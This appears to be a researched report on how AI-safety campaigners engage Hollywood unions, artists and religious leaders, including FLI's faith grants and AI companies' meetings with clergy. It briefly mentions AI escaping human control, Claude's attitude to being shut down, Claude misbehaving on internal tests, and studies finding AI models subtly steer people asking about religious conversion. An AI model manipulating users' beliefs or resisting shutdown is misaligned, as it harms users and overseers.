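Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and Duke University puts the fall in production jobs at over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. Using these figures to warn about AI would be misleading, because they do not separate AI's effect from those of both strikes, the retreat from the streaming boom and the movement of filming out of California. The crew union, IATSE, accepts AI as a tool for its members provided that they do not lose their jobs to it.

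### Copied voices and faces

In 2023, actors worried about being scanned to make digital replicas. The studios called their offer on replicas "groundbreaking" because it required consent and a minimum payment. The union replied that a single payment would let a studio use an actor's likeness "for the rest of eternity" (The Ringer, 2023). The actors' strike ended that November with rules on consent and pay for replicas.

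Musicians made a gentler appeal the next spring, addressing technology companies as partners. The signers of their letter about AI mimicry included Billie Eilish, Jon Bon Jovi and the estates of Bob Marley and Frank Sinatra. The letter also said that responsible AI had "enormous potential to advance human creativity". The executive director of the Artist Rights Alliance, which organized the letter, said, "We're not thinking about legislation here," according to Fortune (2024).

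By late 2025, OpenAI had released Sora 2, which generates realistic video, and a production company was promoting Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated character, as an actress whom talent agents could sign. Sean Astin and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said that Norwood "is not a person" and that the software behind the character had learned from performers' work "without permission, without credit and without compensation". Their objection was to the lack of consent, and TheWrap reported that they gave OpenAI credit for a feature that lets users make a replica of themselves and decide whether others may use it.

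This campaign has produced many proposals. Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*, described the union's attempt to make studios pay for using AI characters. Cate Blanchett co-founded RSL Media, a nonprofit that launched in May 2026 with a "Human Consent Standard". Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) explains that the standard lets anyone declare, in machine-readable form, whether AI systems may use their work, voice or likeness. The declaration protects people only if AI companies choose to honour it or a law requires them to.

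No such federal law exists yet. In late November 2026, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised AI replicas, while lawmakers debated its effect on free speech (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

Of the four frames, this one applies most easily to people outside the arts, because anyone's face can be copied. The actor Erik Passoja, interviewed in Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood*, has testified to California legislators in favour of several AI bills, including one on pornographic deepfakes, which also harm people who don't work in film.

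### The worth of human creativity

CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, adopted a declaration in Paris that calls human creativity "a defining force of expression, culture, identity and progress". The principles of GEMA, the German music rights society, include cultural diversity as well as licensing and fair pay. In September 2026, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt compared the AI actor Tilly Norwood with Donald Duck. He argued that artists' work made both characters possible, but that a performance needs a performer (quoted in Lavin, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Compares AI Actor Tilly Norwood to Donald Duck*).

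Payment cannot fully resolve this complaint. Even if a studio pays a songwriter generously to license their catalogue, no person will have written the song that AI generates from it. The creativity frame is therefore probably closest to what safety campaigners fear, which is that machines will push people out of the things they do, whether or not anyone is paid.

Artists also disagree most about this frame. In 2023 a group of artists who use generative AI defended it in a letter to Senator Chuck Schumer and Congress. In the letter, published by Creative Commons, they argue that art has traditionally favoured people with money, able bodies and the right connections, and that the new tools lower those barriers. A leaflet that calls all AI-assisted work soulless would insult these artists.

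Some of Hollywood's most powerful people have tried to distinguish more finely between uses of AI. The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute began private meetings between filmmakers and technologists in November 2023. The group released its first public document in August 2026, after a gathering of 120 people. Rushfield (2026), who attended the meetings, explains in *First Look* that the group objects to the term "AI" because it can mean either a familiar editing tool or a machine-made performance that replaces an actor. The group wants a separate name, "Human Generative Workflows", for uses in which a person keeps detailed control. An audience that makes such distinctions will notice if a safety campaigner moves from image generators to superintelligence without explanation.

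### What creative workers tell surveys

Surveys of creative workers especially support the first two frames. About 800 members of the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, responded to its survey in January 2024. Of these, 26% of the illustrators and 36% of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM surveyed their members at around the same time, and 71% of respondents feared that AI would leave music creators unable to make a living.

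Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025). About half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Fifty-nine percent said they knew companies had trained AI on their writing without permission or payment, and 39% said their income had already suffered. A third of the novelists used AI themselves, mostly for tasks such as looking up information.

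People who are upset about AI may be more likely to answer surveys about it, so these percentages could overstate how common the worries are. A translator who loses commissions also cannot always know whether AI is the reason. But the surveys had similar results, and unions have chosen to bargain over the same concerns.

These surveys of creative workers cover catastrophic risk much less. Their main findings concern income, consent, credit and the value of human work, so a campaigner cannot learn from them how many illustrators fear a loss of human control over AI, or whether that fear would rank above worries about being paid.

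### The Creators Coalition on AI

The Creators Coalition on AI, which announced itself in December 2025, is the organisation best placed to connect these worries with the wider debate. Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, started it. The other founders include Gordon-Levitt, the producers Jonathan Wang and Janet Yang, and the writers David Goyer and Lynn Renee Maxcy. They began work in mid-2025 and spent more than six months talking to leaders and members of the major Hollywood unions, guilds, studios and agencies, according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*.

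More than 500 people had signed when the Creators' Coalition on AI launched. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* names Natalie Portman, Paul McCartney and Guillermo del Toro among the supporters. The founders wanted to include more than film stars, and in the launch message, HITRECORD's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt invited YouTubers, podcasters and newsletter writers, along with the skilled people who work around artists.

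The coalition has four aims, which match the four frames closely:

- transparency, consent and compensation when AI companies use people's work and data
- protection of jobs, with plans for those whose work changes
- safeguards against misuse and deepfakes
- preserving human authorship in the creative process

Its founders write that "this is not a full rejection of AI" and that the technology "is here". They acknowledge its commercial potential and say it could bring real creative progress, but argue that the large companies are deploying it too fast and without shared standards. At the launch, Gordon-Levitt called the technology "super exciting" and said the threat came from the "unethical business practices" of many big AI companies.

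This moderation has a practical purpose. The coalition wants to be a "central coordinating hub" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI*, 2026) where rivals can agree on definitions and good practice. Studios and directors who already use AI would be unlikely to join a body that wanted to abolish it. Ben Affleck, for example, supports the coalition and has used generative AI in his own work.

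Gordon-Levitt described a sequence of tactics, starting with public pressure and collective action, then perhaps lawsuits, and eventually legislation. In 2026 the coalition has been most visible at the first stage. For example, Yang and Gordon-Levitt presented its plans for standards at a session of the Sundance Institute's Story Forum. Press coverage still tends to describe its principles and famous supporters, with little about results. In October, ten months after the launch, The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026) summarised the same aims. The contract terms, lawsuits and bills described above came mainly from older organisations with members, money and the power to strike.

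None of the four aims concerns superintelligence. Even if a coalition achieved all four, OpenAI could still be free to build superintelligence, provided that the company licensed its training data and did not use actors' faces.

### From training data to superintelligence

Safety campaigners link artists' complaints about AI to its wider risks by arguing that the same companies are acting without consent in both cases. OpenAI, Google and Meta train models on creative work, and all three are pursuing far more powerful AI. Campaigners say the companies did not ask artists before using their work and are not asking the public before building these more powerful systems. Gordon-Levitt made this link in his video for the October 2025 superintelligence statement. TheWrap reported that he invited people to sign if they were worried about the future these companies were bringing "without permission".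 Astin and Crabtree-Ireland used the same phrase about performers' work.

It is fair to connect a company's use of pirated books to AI risk, but the connection supports some claims better than others. A company that used pirated books when it could have bought them has shown how it behaves under competitive pressure, and that pressure will increase as the potential rewards grow. This is a good reason to distrust its promises about safety. However, an artist could accept everything said about the pirated books and still doubt that superintelligence is possible or that it would be dangerous, because the piracy is not evidence of either.

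The argument about consent is weaker than it sounds, because "consent" changes its meaning halfway through. An illustrator can license a drawing, name a price or refuse, and the illustrator next door can decide differently. Nobody can give individual consent to a machine that might endanger everyone. The superintelligence statement asks instead for strong public support, a collective decision in which the illustrator has one voice among millions. (Whether a licensing deal would end artists' interest in the larger question is a separate problem.)

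The link also doesn't apply to some of the firms that many artists are angriest at, which make only image, music or video generators and have no plan to build superintelligence. A campaigner using this argument would therefore do better to name a company to which both complaints apply. Anthropic is an obvious choice, since it settled with authors over pirated books and its own staff warn that advanced AI could kill people.

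Gordon-Levitt himself moves between the two causes, and what he asks for depends on where he is speaking.

| Date | Setting | What he objected to | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Video for the superintelligence statement | One product that does everything, built for profit | No superintelligence until it is provably safe and the public wants it |
| December 2025 | Launch of the Creators Coalition on AI | Unethical business practices | Creators to organise for better rules |
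| September 2026 | TIME100 AI Impact Dinner | The way AI companies operate today | The law to be "shutting them down" |
| October 2026 | *New York Times* interview at the United Nations | The decline of democracy and empathy, and companies that want to take over the whole economy | The public to become informed |

*‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’* (Dodds, 2026) reports the dinner speech, which is much harsher than anything in the coalition's launch. The other positions are more compatible than they first appear. In the 2025 video, Gordon-Levitt asked why companies could not build one tool to help cure diseases and another for national security. Someone who likes specialised tools can be excited about AI in film and still want a ban on a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. Kwan also signed the superintelligence statement, so at least two of the coalition's founders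 hold both views.

The coalition has not adopted the ban, and a campaigner should not imply that it has. Its supporters signed up for four other aims, and some would probably be surprised to see their names attached to the ban.

Organised creative workers have supported AI safety laws that reach beyond their own trade. SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. More than 125 actors, directors and musicians also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it. The union later organised against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and it backs the Pro-Human AI Declaration. These endorsements do not show what motivated the union's members, because a union can have several reasons to endorse a bill, including a wish for allies.

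Nobody appears to have published a test of catastrophic-risk messages on artists or other creative workers. The message about creators' copyright that did so well in Diffusion's dial tests was tested on the general public. The "without permission" argument might work very well on illustrators, or they might resent seeing their grievance used to introduce someone else's.

### Artists as messengers

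Artists also warn other people about AI, and Gordon-Levitt has done so most persistently. Before signing the superintelligence statement, he made a video essay for the *New York Times* about chatbots that offer children "synthetic intimacy". In March 2026, the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum appointed him a voluntary advocate for "human-centric digital governance".

When asked why anyone should listen to an actor, he replied, "Don't listen to an actor." He recommended the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and the work of Yoshua Bengio, and described himself as a "shortcut" for people who would not read them. This is a good answer, because an actor has no authority on whether an AI system will escape control but can bring a large audience to someone who does. He also refused to name his greatest fear, saying that doing so would reduce the subject to "one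 sound bite of fear". That may not suit campaigners, who tend to recruit celebrities for their sound bites.

Films offer more room to explore AI risk. Kwan helped to produce *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that premiered at Sundance in January 2026. In it, the director Daniel Roher questions both people who fear AI and people who are building it. Gordon-Levitt has been working on a thriller about AI with Rachel McAdams. Fiction also leaves audiences with sometimes unhelpful images of AI. *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* (Cheng, 2026), a Hollywood trade article on extinction warnings, immediately refers to *Terminator 2*. Because of such associations, PauseAI tells its speakers not to begin with science fiction.

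No published study seems to have measured how any of these performances affected their audiences' views of AI. Climate change offers a rough comparison. In a 2004 survey, the researcher Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about a sudden ice age, were more worried about climate change than those who had not. People who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, which would explain some of the gap. A survey about an AI documentary would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because people rarely see a documentary by chance. A randomised experiment would give much clearer evidence than box-office figures or applause.

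Famous artists may also be poor messengers to less famous ones, because a star can refuse a bad contract and an illustrator who lives from one commission to the next often can't. But a star's face is valuable enough to copy, so both share a complaint about the use of their likeness. No test has compared how working artists respond to a celebrity and to another working artist.

### The suspicion of hype

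In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Executives of several AI companies also gave warnings. The Verge then asked Hollywood for its reaction. The studios did not reply, but SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East did, and entertainment unions urged the public to "stay focused on what's already happening", according to the article quoted in Labor Heritage Foundation's *WHAT WE'RE READING* (2026).

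Hollywood's trade press was also unmoved by warnings that AI could end the world. Cheng called the warnings laudable but thought they distracted from the need to oversee the companies. Barmack (2026), in *What Happens When AI Goes Rogue Inside Netflix, Disney and Paramount?*, related the danger to producers' own work, writing that before AI destroys humanity, "it might release your movie without you".

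Some critics go further and call extinction talk advertising. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that those who predict doom and those who predict paradise both exaggerate what the technology can do. An executive who says that a product might end civilisation is also telling investors that it is very powerful, while the illustrators whose drawings went into it remain unpaid. Artists have particular cause to be suspicious, since companies that would prefer not to pay them have often told them that AI is unstoppable. It is unknown how many artists hold this view, because nobody seems to have surveyed them about it.

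The suspicion is reasonable for executives, but they are only some of the people giving the warning. Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading companies, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Bengio is an academic. A claim can also be true even if it is useful to a company, just as a drug manufacturer can profit from a real disease. Judging whether AI systems could escape human control requires evidence about the systems, which an artist can get from people who aren't selling them.

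Suspecting that AI executives are bluffing about superintelligence doesn't give artists a reason to oppose a ban on it. If they are bluffing and nobody can build it, an illustrator loses nothing from a ban, and if they aren't, the illustrator needs the ban as much as anyone. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while publicly warning about the dangers of AI, so an artist who thinks the warnings are only marketing could support binding rules to find out whether that's true.

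The unions' own objection is harder to answer because it concerns priorities rather than hype. A union may get only one meeting with a senator this year. If its members are losing work now, it has good reason to use that meeting to discuss the NO FAKES Act, even if its officials believe everything Coxon said. Safety campaigners can respond by taking on some of the unions' work, such as lobbying for creators' bills. This would take time but might make the unions more willing to listen.

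Campaigners could also cite different people. PauseAI usually cites the AI companies' own predictions, which could backfire with illustrators who believe those companies stole from them. Citing a researcher who resigned from one of the companies would be safer.

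## Who is bringing AI risk to religious communities, and through which concerns?

Religious communities, like the Hollywood unions, had leaders, members and meeting places long before anyone warned them about AI. FLI now devotes staff, grants and events to persuading religious leaders to declare some kinds of AI off limits. In 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies also sought out clergy, mainly for advice on how a chatbot should behave.

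### Why campaigners want clergy

The size of religious communities is part of their appeal to groups warning about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* estimates that about 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, and criticizes strategic discussions of AI for largely leaving out their views.

Congregations are also already organised. A pastor speaks to many of the same people every week, and a church already has a room, a mailing list and probably a study group it could use to discuss AI. A study group can spend a month on the subject, compared with the five minutes a reader might give an open letter.

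Clergy also have a moral authority that technical experts lack. A computer scientist may know whether a system is likely to escape control, but has no special expertise on whether people should hand their decisions to machines. FLI wants religious leaders to answer that second question.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, works on teaching materials for clergy with FLI's support. Its *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) calls religious leaders "among the most trusted voices in many communities". National polls only partly support this assertion.

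In December 2025, Gallup asked Americans to rate the honesty and ethics of 21 occupations. Only 27% rated clergy high or very high, a record low, while 48% rated them average and 18% rated them low (Good Faith Media, *Survey Finds Americans’ Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low*, 2026). Nurses scored 75% and doctors 57% in the same poll (Gallup, *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*). In 2018, Christians were only slightly more likely than adults overall to rate clergy highly, at 42% against 37% (Christianity Today, 2019).

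A campaign that sets a pastor against a technology executive needs the pastor to be more trusted than the executive, though not more than a nurse. Gallup found that more Americans rated business executives' ethics low than high, while the reverse was true for clergy. The poll asked about clergy as a profession, and someone who has known the same minister for twenty years may trust that minister completely and still think poorly of other clergy.

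Republicans rated clergy 15 points higher than Democrats did, but rated journalists and union leaders 33 points lower. Conservatives may therefore be less receptive to a warning about AI from a newspaper or a union than to one from a pastor.

Most Americans, however, don't want pastors to go very far into politics. *How Americans Feel About Religion's Influence in Government and Public Life* (Rotolo and Smith, 2026) reports an April Pew Research Center survey of 3,592 adults. Two-thirds of respondents, and 61% of Republicans, said that houses of worship should keep out of political matters, and 79% of respondents said they should not endorse candidates. A sermon about human dignity in an age of AI probably stays within those limits, but one that ends by asking everyone to call their senator about a particular bill may not.

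### What believers think about AI

Lifeway Research, which studies American churches, surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers in September 2025 for *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of those surveyed, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs. But only 42% would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI, and 43% would not.

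The churchgoers most concerned about AI are often not the ones who most want a sermon on it. Among those with some college education, 67% were concerned and 38% wanted a sermon, compared with 56% and 51% of those with a bachelor's degree. The pattern is similar by age. About half of churchgoers under 50 would value a sermon, compared with a third of those aged 65 and over, yet people aged 30 to 49 were more likely than the oldest group to say they weren't concerned. Some of those who want a sermon may be hoping for advice about a tool they already use, and would be surprised by a warning about superintelligence.

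In late 2025, the research firm Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults and 442 Protestant pastors in partnership with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. It found that 44% of practising Christians use AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. A third want their pastor's guidance on AI, but only 12% of pastors feel ready to give it, which leaves an opening for anyone offering a ready-made curriculum.

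According to Christianity Daily, Barna found that 34% of practising Christians think spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Zheng et al. (2026) argue in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that wariness of chatbots and openness to them can coexist among religious people, so campaigners should not expect a congregation to be hostile to AI simply because it is devout.

Pastors worry mostly about reliability. When Lifeway offered them six possible problems with using AI in ministry, 84% were concerned that AI-generated content contains errors and needs editing, according to Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026). The most theological item on the list, that God has always shared his Word through people and AI is not a person, concerned 55%. All six were problems with AI as a tool for tasks such as preparing sermons. A pastor can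 worry that a chatbot will misquote a source without being any closer to worrying that AI will escape human control.

### The Future of Life Institute's religious grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, to nonprofits such as seminaries, denominations, universities and religious publications. FLI accepted applications until 2 February 2026 and expected most requests to fall between $100,000 and $150,000. The $1.5 million maximum was less than a fifth of the $8 million ceiling for FLI's Protect What's Human advertising campaign.

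The grants could fund teaching particular religious groups about AI or organising believers at the grassroots. Applicants could hire organisers, run events, make videos or poll their members. They could not use the money for lobbying, as American law defines it, or to support political candidates. The ban on supporting candidates also keeps them away from electioneering in churches, which most people dislike.

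Projects could last up to three years, but FLI gave priority to those that could show impact within one, and planned to pay only the first year's money at the start. It cited the speed of AI development as the reason. The rule favours work that quickly produces visible results, such as a conference or a declaration, over slower work, such as a seminary's three-year study of the theology of work.

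FLI also required every proposal to name moral red lines, meaning uses or kinds of AI that the religious group believes nobody should ever build or allow. This helps a campaign by turning general unease into a position that a legislator could act on, and by making the religious group, rather than FLI, the author of that position.

FLI told applicants that each group was free to set its own red lines, and then offered two examples. A May 2025 letter from evangelical leaders to President Trump welcomed powerful AI tools but rejected "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and an appeal to Pope Leo XIV called for a prohibition on superintelligence. FLI also referred applicants to its own position on AI so that they could "assess alignment". Applicants could easily tell which red lines the funder liked, which matters when judging how independent the resulting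 statements are.

The institute chose sixteen projects. If it gave away the full $1.5 million, the average grant was about $94,000.

| Tradition | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Christian | 4 | The Gospel Coalition's podcast and leader training; a curriculum from Wheaton College on the dangers of "social AI" |
| Orthodox Christian | 2 | Scholars from five Orthodox churches studying AI's effect on persons, children and family |
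| Catholic | 2 | A Washington event by the media organisation New Polity |
| Other Christian | 3 | Monthly online sessions for Presbyterian and other clergy; a Latter-day Saint conference; a network of about 350 churches drawing up red lines |
| Muslim | 2 | A declaration by scholars from across the Middle East and North Africa |
| Christian and Muslim together | 1 | Training for African religious leaders |
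| Hindu | 1 | A consensus statement from India |
| Jewish | 1 | Education for Reform rabbis |

The winners come from several continents, but eleven of the sixteen are Christian, and none is specifically Buddhist or Sikh. In its short public summaries, FLI describes their work in terms of dignity, children, family and moral boundaries. It says one project will cover everything from child safety to "existential questions", and it mentions the risks of advanced AI in another summary, but none of the summaries names superintelligence or human extinction. The projects themselves may well go further, but a believer who read only the summaries would be unlikely to guess that the funder's main aim is to stop a particular technology.

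Under an earlier programme, FLI had funded similar work by AI and Faith, a group that advises technology companies on ethics, and the Institute for Security and Technology. The two organisations set out to write discussion guides and short videos. They planned to begin with evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, and to create an online hub showing congregations where they could comment on proposed policies. Separately, the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good at the University of Notre Dame gives grants for faith-based work on AI, with money from the Lilly Endowment. Recipients include secondary schools and a parish.

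### Eight concerns and the beliefs behind them

FLI gave applicants a list of eight concerns that their projects might address. The list also works as a messaging framework, because each concern connects AI to something religious people already care about. FLI itself names some of these commitments, such as the dignity of work. The other pairings below are interpretation.

| Concern | How FLI presents it | Existing commitment |
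|---|---|---|
| Goals of AI's builders | Some want to create "an AI god" or merge people with machines | Worship of God alone, and distrust of human pride |
| Replacement and extinction | Machines without souls could take over vital decisions, and humanity might not survive | The unique worth of human beings and their responsibility for moral choices |
| Religious liberty | Small, largely secular groups control systems that influence belief | Freedom to live by one's faith and to refuse a technology |
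| Representation of views | Decisions about AI take little account of believers | The duty to speak for one's faith in public |
| Labour | Mass unemployment could harm families and congregations | The dignity of the worker |
| Protection of the vulnerable | Chatbots manipulate the young, the weak and the lonely | Care for those who cannot protect themselves |
| Communities | AI companions replace human relationships | Fellowship and worship in person |
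| Positive futures | Believers should describe the world they want | Hope, and the primacy of people over machines |

FLI phrases nearly all of this as questions, such as what religious traditions say about handing vital decisions to machines. This is tactful, since clergy expect to give moral instruction, not to receive it from a think tank. But the questions contain much of FLI's case. For example, FLI asks how religious life can combat AI systems that are "preying on young people." A pastor who thinks the systems are mostly harmless would have to dispute that question before answering it.

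FLI's list cleverly places extinction beside a moral question about giving control to machines that lack "a soul, a moral compass, accountability and human intuition". Scientists who warn about extinction are making a forecast about technology, which clergy have no special ability to judge, but a bishop can answer the moral question with full authority. But that answer doesn't settle the forecast. A congregation could condemn machines that choose military targets and still think it absurd that AI might kill everyone.

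The eight concerns also lead to different demands. Protecting lonely teenagers from manipulative chatbots calls for rules about chatbots, but those rules, like the Creators Coalition's four aims, would not prevent superintelligence. Protecting religious liberty might require only a right to opt out. The concern about labour is closer to FLI's main worry, because unemployment on the scale FLI describes would require AI that can do most jobs. The concerns about an AI god and about replacement apply directly to superintelligence.

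The objection to an AI god doesn't depend on danger, which is awkward for FLI. FLI's October 2025 statement would allow superintelligence once its conditions on safety and public support were met, but a believer who regards the project as idolatry would still have no reason to accept it. FLI and such believers could work together for years before this difference mattered.

Some of FLI's wording suits certain congregations much better than others. The phrases "secular elite" and "rejection of traditional morality" will sound familiar in many conservative churches. They might put off members of a Reform synagogue, which may itself have revised much of traditional morality. The Reform Jewish project that won a grant plans instead to examine AI's impact on social justice.

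### What the AI companies ask of clergy

In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about fifteen Christian leaders to its headquarters for two days of discussion and a private dinner. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) describes the meeting, based on interviews with four of them. Staff wanted advice on the moral development of Claude, the company's chatbot, including how it should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of self-harm. The participants also discussed what attitude Claude should take to being shut down, and whether anyone could call it a "child of God".

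A second meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. At about the same time, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* reports that a Geneva-based interfaith group organised the roundtable and planned others in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helped lead the initiative, said that "regulation can't keep up with this" and hopes it will produce principles that companies will abide by.

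*To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports that Meta, Google and Amazon have sent representatives to the Vatican, and that Microsoft has been especially active in religious outreach.

According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), by May the company had held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than fifteen religious and cross-cultural groups. It wanted to learn how good character forms, and hoped the answers would influence the written principles that guide Claude. It also wanted to tell these groups what it knew about advanced AI and how it thought society should reduce the risks. Clergy who attend may therefore come away with a warning about AI as told by a company that is building it.

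Brian Boyd, FLI's faith liaison in the United States, saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach but also credited some of their staff with "earnest questioning". In that role, he competes with the companies for the same audience. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called the outreach a distraction "at best".

The guests mostly disagree. Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University and attended the March meeting, said that some Christians there had first wondered whether Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of Claude, wanted political allies. Green came to think the company's interest was sincere, as did the other three guests who spoke to the Post. But people who accept such an invitation probably already think well of the host, and two days of good conversation would improve most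 people's opinion further.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests judging companies by their actions rather than their sincerity. This is the better test, because even a sincere company could listen carefully and change nothing. Green recalled that people at the meeting were unsure what to do with the information.

Anthropic reports one concrete result. After a session on how mentors help people act on their values, it gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. With the tool, Claude misbehaved much less on several of the company's internal tests. Anthropic has not yet determined how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The session was with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, so the result is weak evidence that clergy in particular changed anything.

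Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to where these conversations start. A company that asks how to make its chatbot good has already decided to build it, and Baker thinks people should first ask whether they want it at all. FLI and the companies differ most clearly on this point, since FLI asks clergy what nobody should build, while the companies ask for help with what they are already building. A rabbi or imam could reasonably talk to both, but would be mistaken to treat a company's invitation as a substitute for discussing what should not be built.

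### Whose religion?

Critics also worry that the companies will favour some traditions over others. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told Fauria that outsiders often think of a religion as a rule book. That description fits faiths based on scripture, chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, much better than faiths that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. A company that looks for moral rules could hear mostly from traditions that present themselves as sets of rules.

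Blending different moral views also has drawbacks. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's independent Oversight Board, fears that AI "mixes it all up, and therefore makes sense of none of it". Anthropic says it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political views with equal depth, without adopting any one tradition's worldview.

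Some evidence suggests that AI models already fall short of that standard. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes three studies by a group of universities, which found that AI systems tend to leave religious perspectives out of their answers to personal questions, and that they subtly steer people who ask about conversion towards some faiths and away from others. The findings don't show that meetings with clergy caused or fixed this bias.

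Keane's criticism also applies to FLI. By asking every applicant for red lines, FLI assumed that each tradition could express its objections to AI as prohibitions. That is fairly easy for a church that regularly issues doctrinal statements, but may be harder for a community that teaches mainly through ritual and practice. Carozza's criticism applies much less to FLI, because each group writes its own statement and nobody has to combine them into a single position.

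### What the outreach has produced

In November 2024, FLI helped bring Christian and Muslim leaders together in Abuja. They agreed that religious leaders should take a lead on AI in Nigeria, and two national newspapers covered their statement. With FLI's support, 25 African bishops and archbishops spent two days discussing AI in Nairobi in July 2025. The appeal to Pope Leo came out of a Vatican workshop that September, attended by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. Leading Latter-day Saints met in Salt Lake City that November, at an event run by a group FLI supports.

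Religious leaders also took part in the wider campaign. Richardson describes in *Keep the Future Human* the January 2026 conference in New Orleans that ended with the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Participants valued religious communities as "trust networks" but noted that many of these communities felt unprepared to deal with AI. They stressed the importance of listening to the communities' worries about young people, jobs and powerlessness.

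The Pope's letter on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared in May 2026 and drew far more attention to the subject than any workshop could. It is unclear whether FLI influenced the letter. At a Vatican event in October 2024, Tegmark had urged the Catholic Church to provide moral leadership on AI, but Leo had spoken about AI since the start of his papacy. FLI quickly made use of the letter. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) recounts a gathering about it that FLI's religion team convened in Washington in June.

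These activities show that FLI can bring senior religious figures together and help them agree on a text, but not that any ordinary worshippers have changed their minds. The 25 bishops in Nairobi might between them reach an enormous number of churchgoers, or they might have turned to more urgent matters when they got home. The 2026 grants will not have run for a full year until about the middle of 2027, and a well-attended conference could satisfy FLI's requirement of impact within a year.

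Measuring a change in opinion would be fairly easy for the projects that supply teaching materials. A project could choose at random which churches get the course this year and which get it next year, then survey members of both groups before the second group starts. Members of one church tend to think alike, so each extra person from the same church adds less information than a person from a new one. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

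effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of people surveyed, *m* is the number from each church and *ρ* measures how alike members of the same church are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). If a project surveyed 50 people in each of 40 churches and *ρ* were 0.05, its 2,000 responses would be equivalent to only about 580 independent ones. Surveying 20 people in each of 100 churches would raise that to about 1,026 with the same number of responses, but the project would have to persuade 60 more pastors to take part.

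## How does the message change from one religious tradition to another?

Evangelical pastors, the Pope, Latter-day Saints and Muslim writers have all published concerns about AI since 2025. The Future of Life Institute hosts an evangelical letter to President Trump, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), and supports *Organized Intelligence*, Faith Matters' programme for Latter-day Saints. Pope Leo XIV set out his concerns in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching). MuslimMatters (2025), an online magazine, published an essay on the Islamic principles by which believers should judge AI.

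| Text | What is threatened | Who is responsible | Belief invoked | What readers should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical letter | Work, human control, "our way of life" | "Nefarious actors" and, by implication, people with commercial motives | Divine providence | Trump should create an advisory council and win the AI race safely |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Human dignity, truth, work and peace | People who make technology their only principle or use it to concentrate power | Babel and Jerusalem, Catholic social teaching | Adopt AI prudently, "disarm" it and practise restraint |
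| Organized Intelligence | Human agency, economic opportunity, social stability | "Unchecked" development, with nobody named | Continuous revelation and agency | Study AI and help to shape policy |
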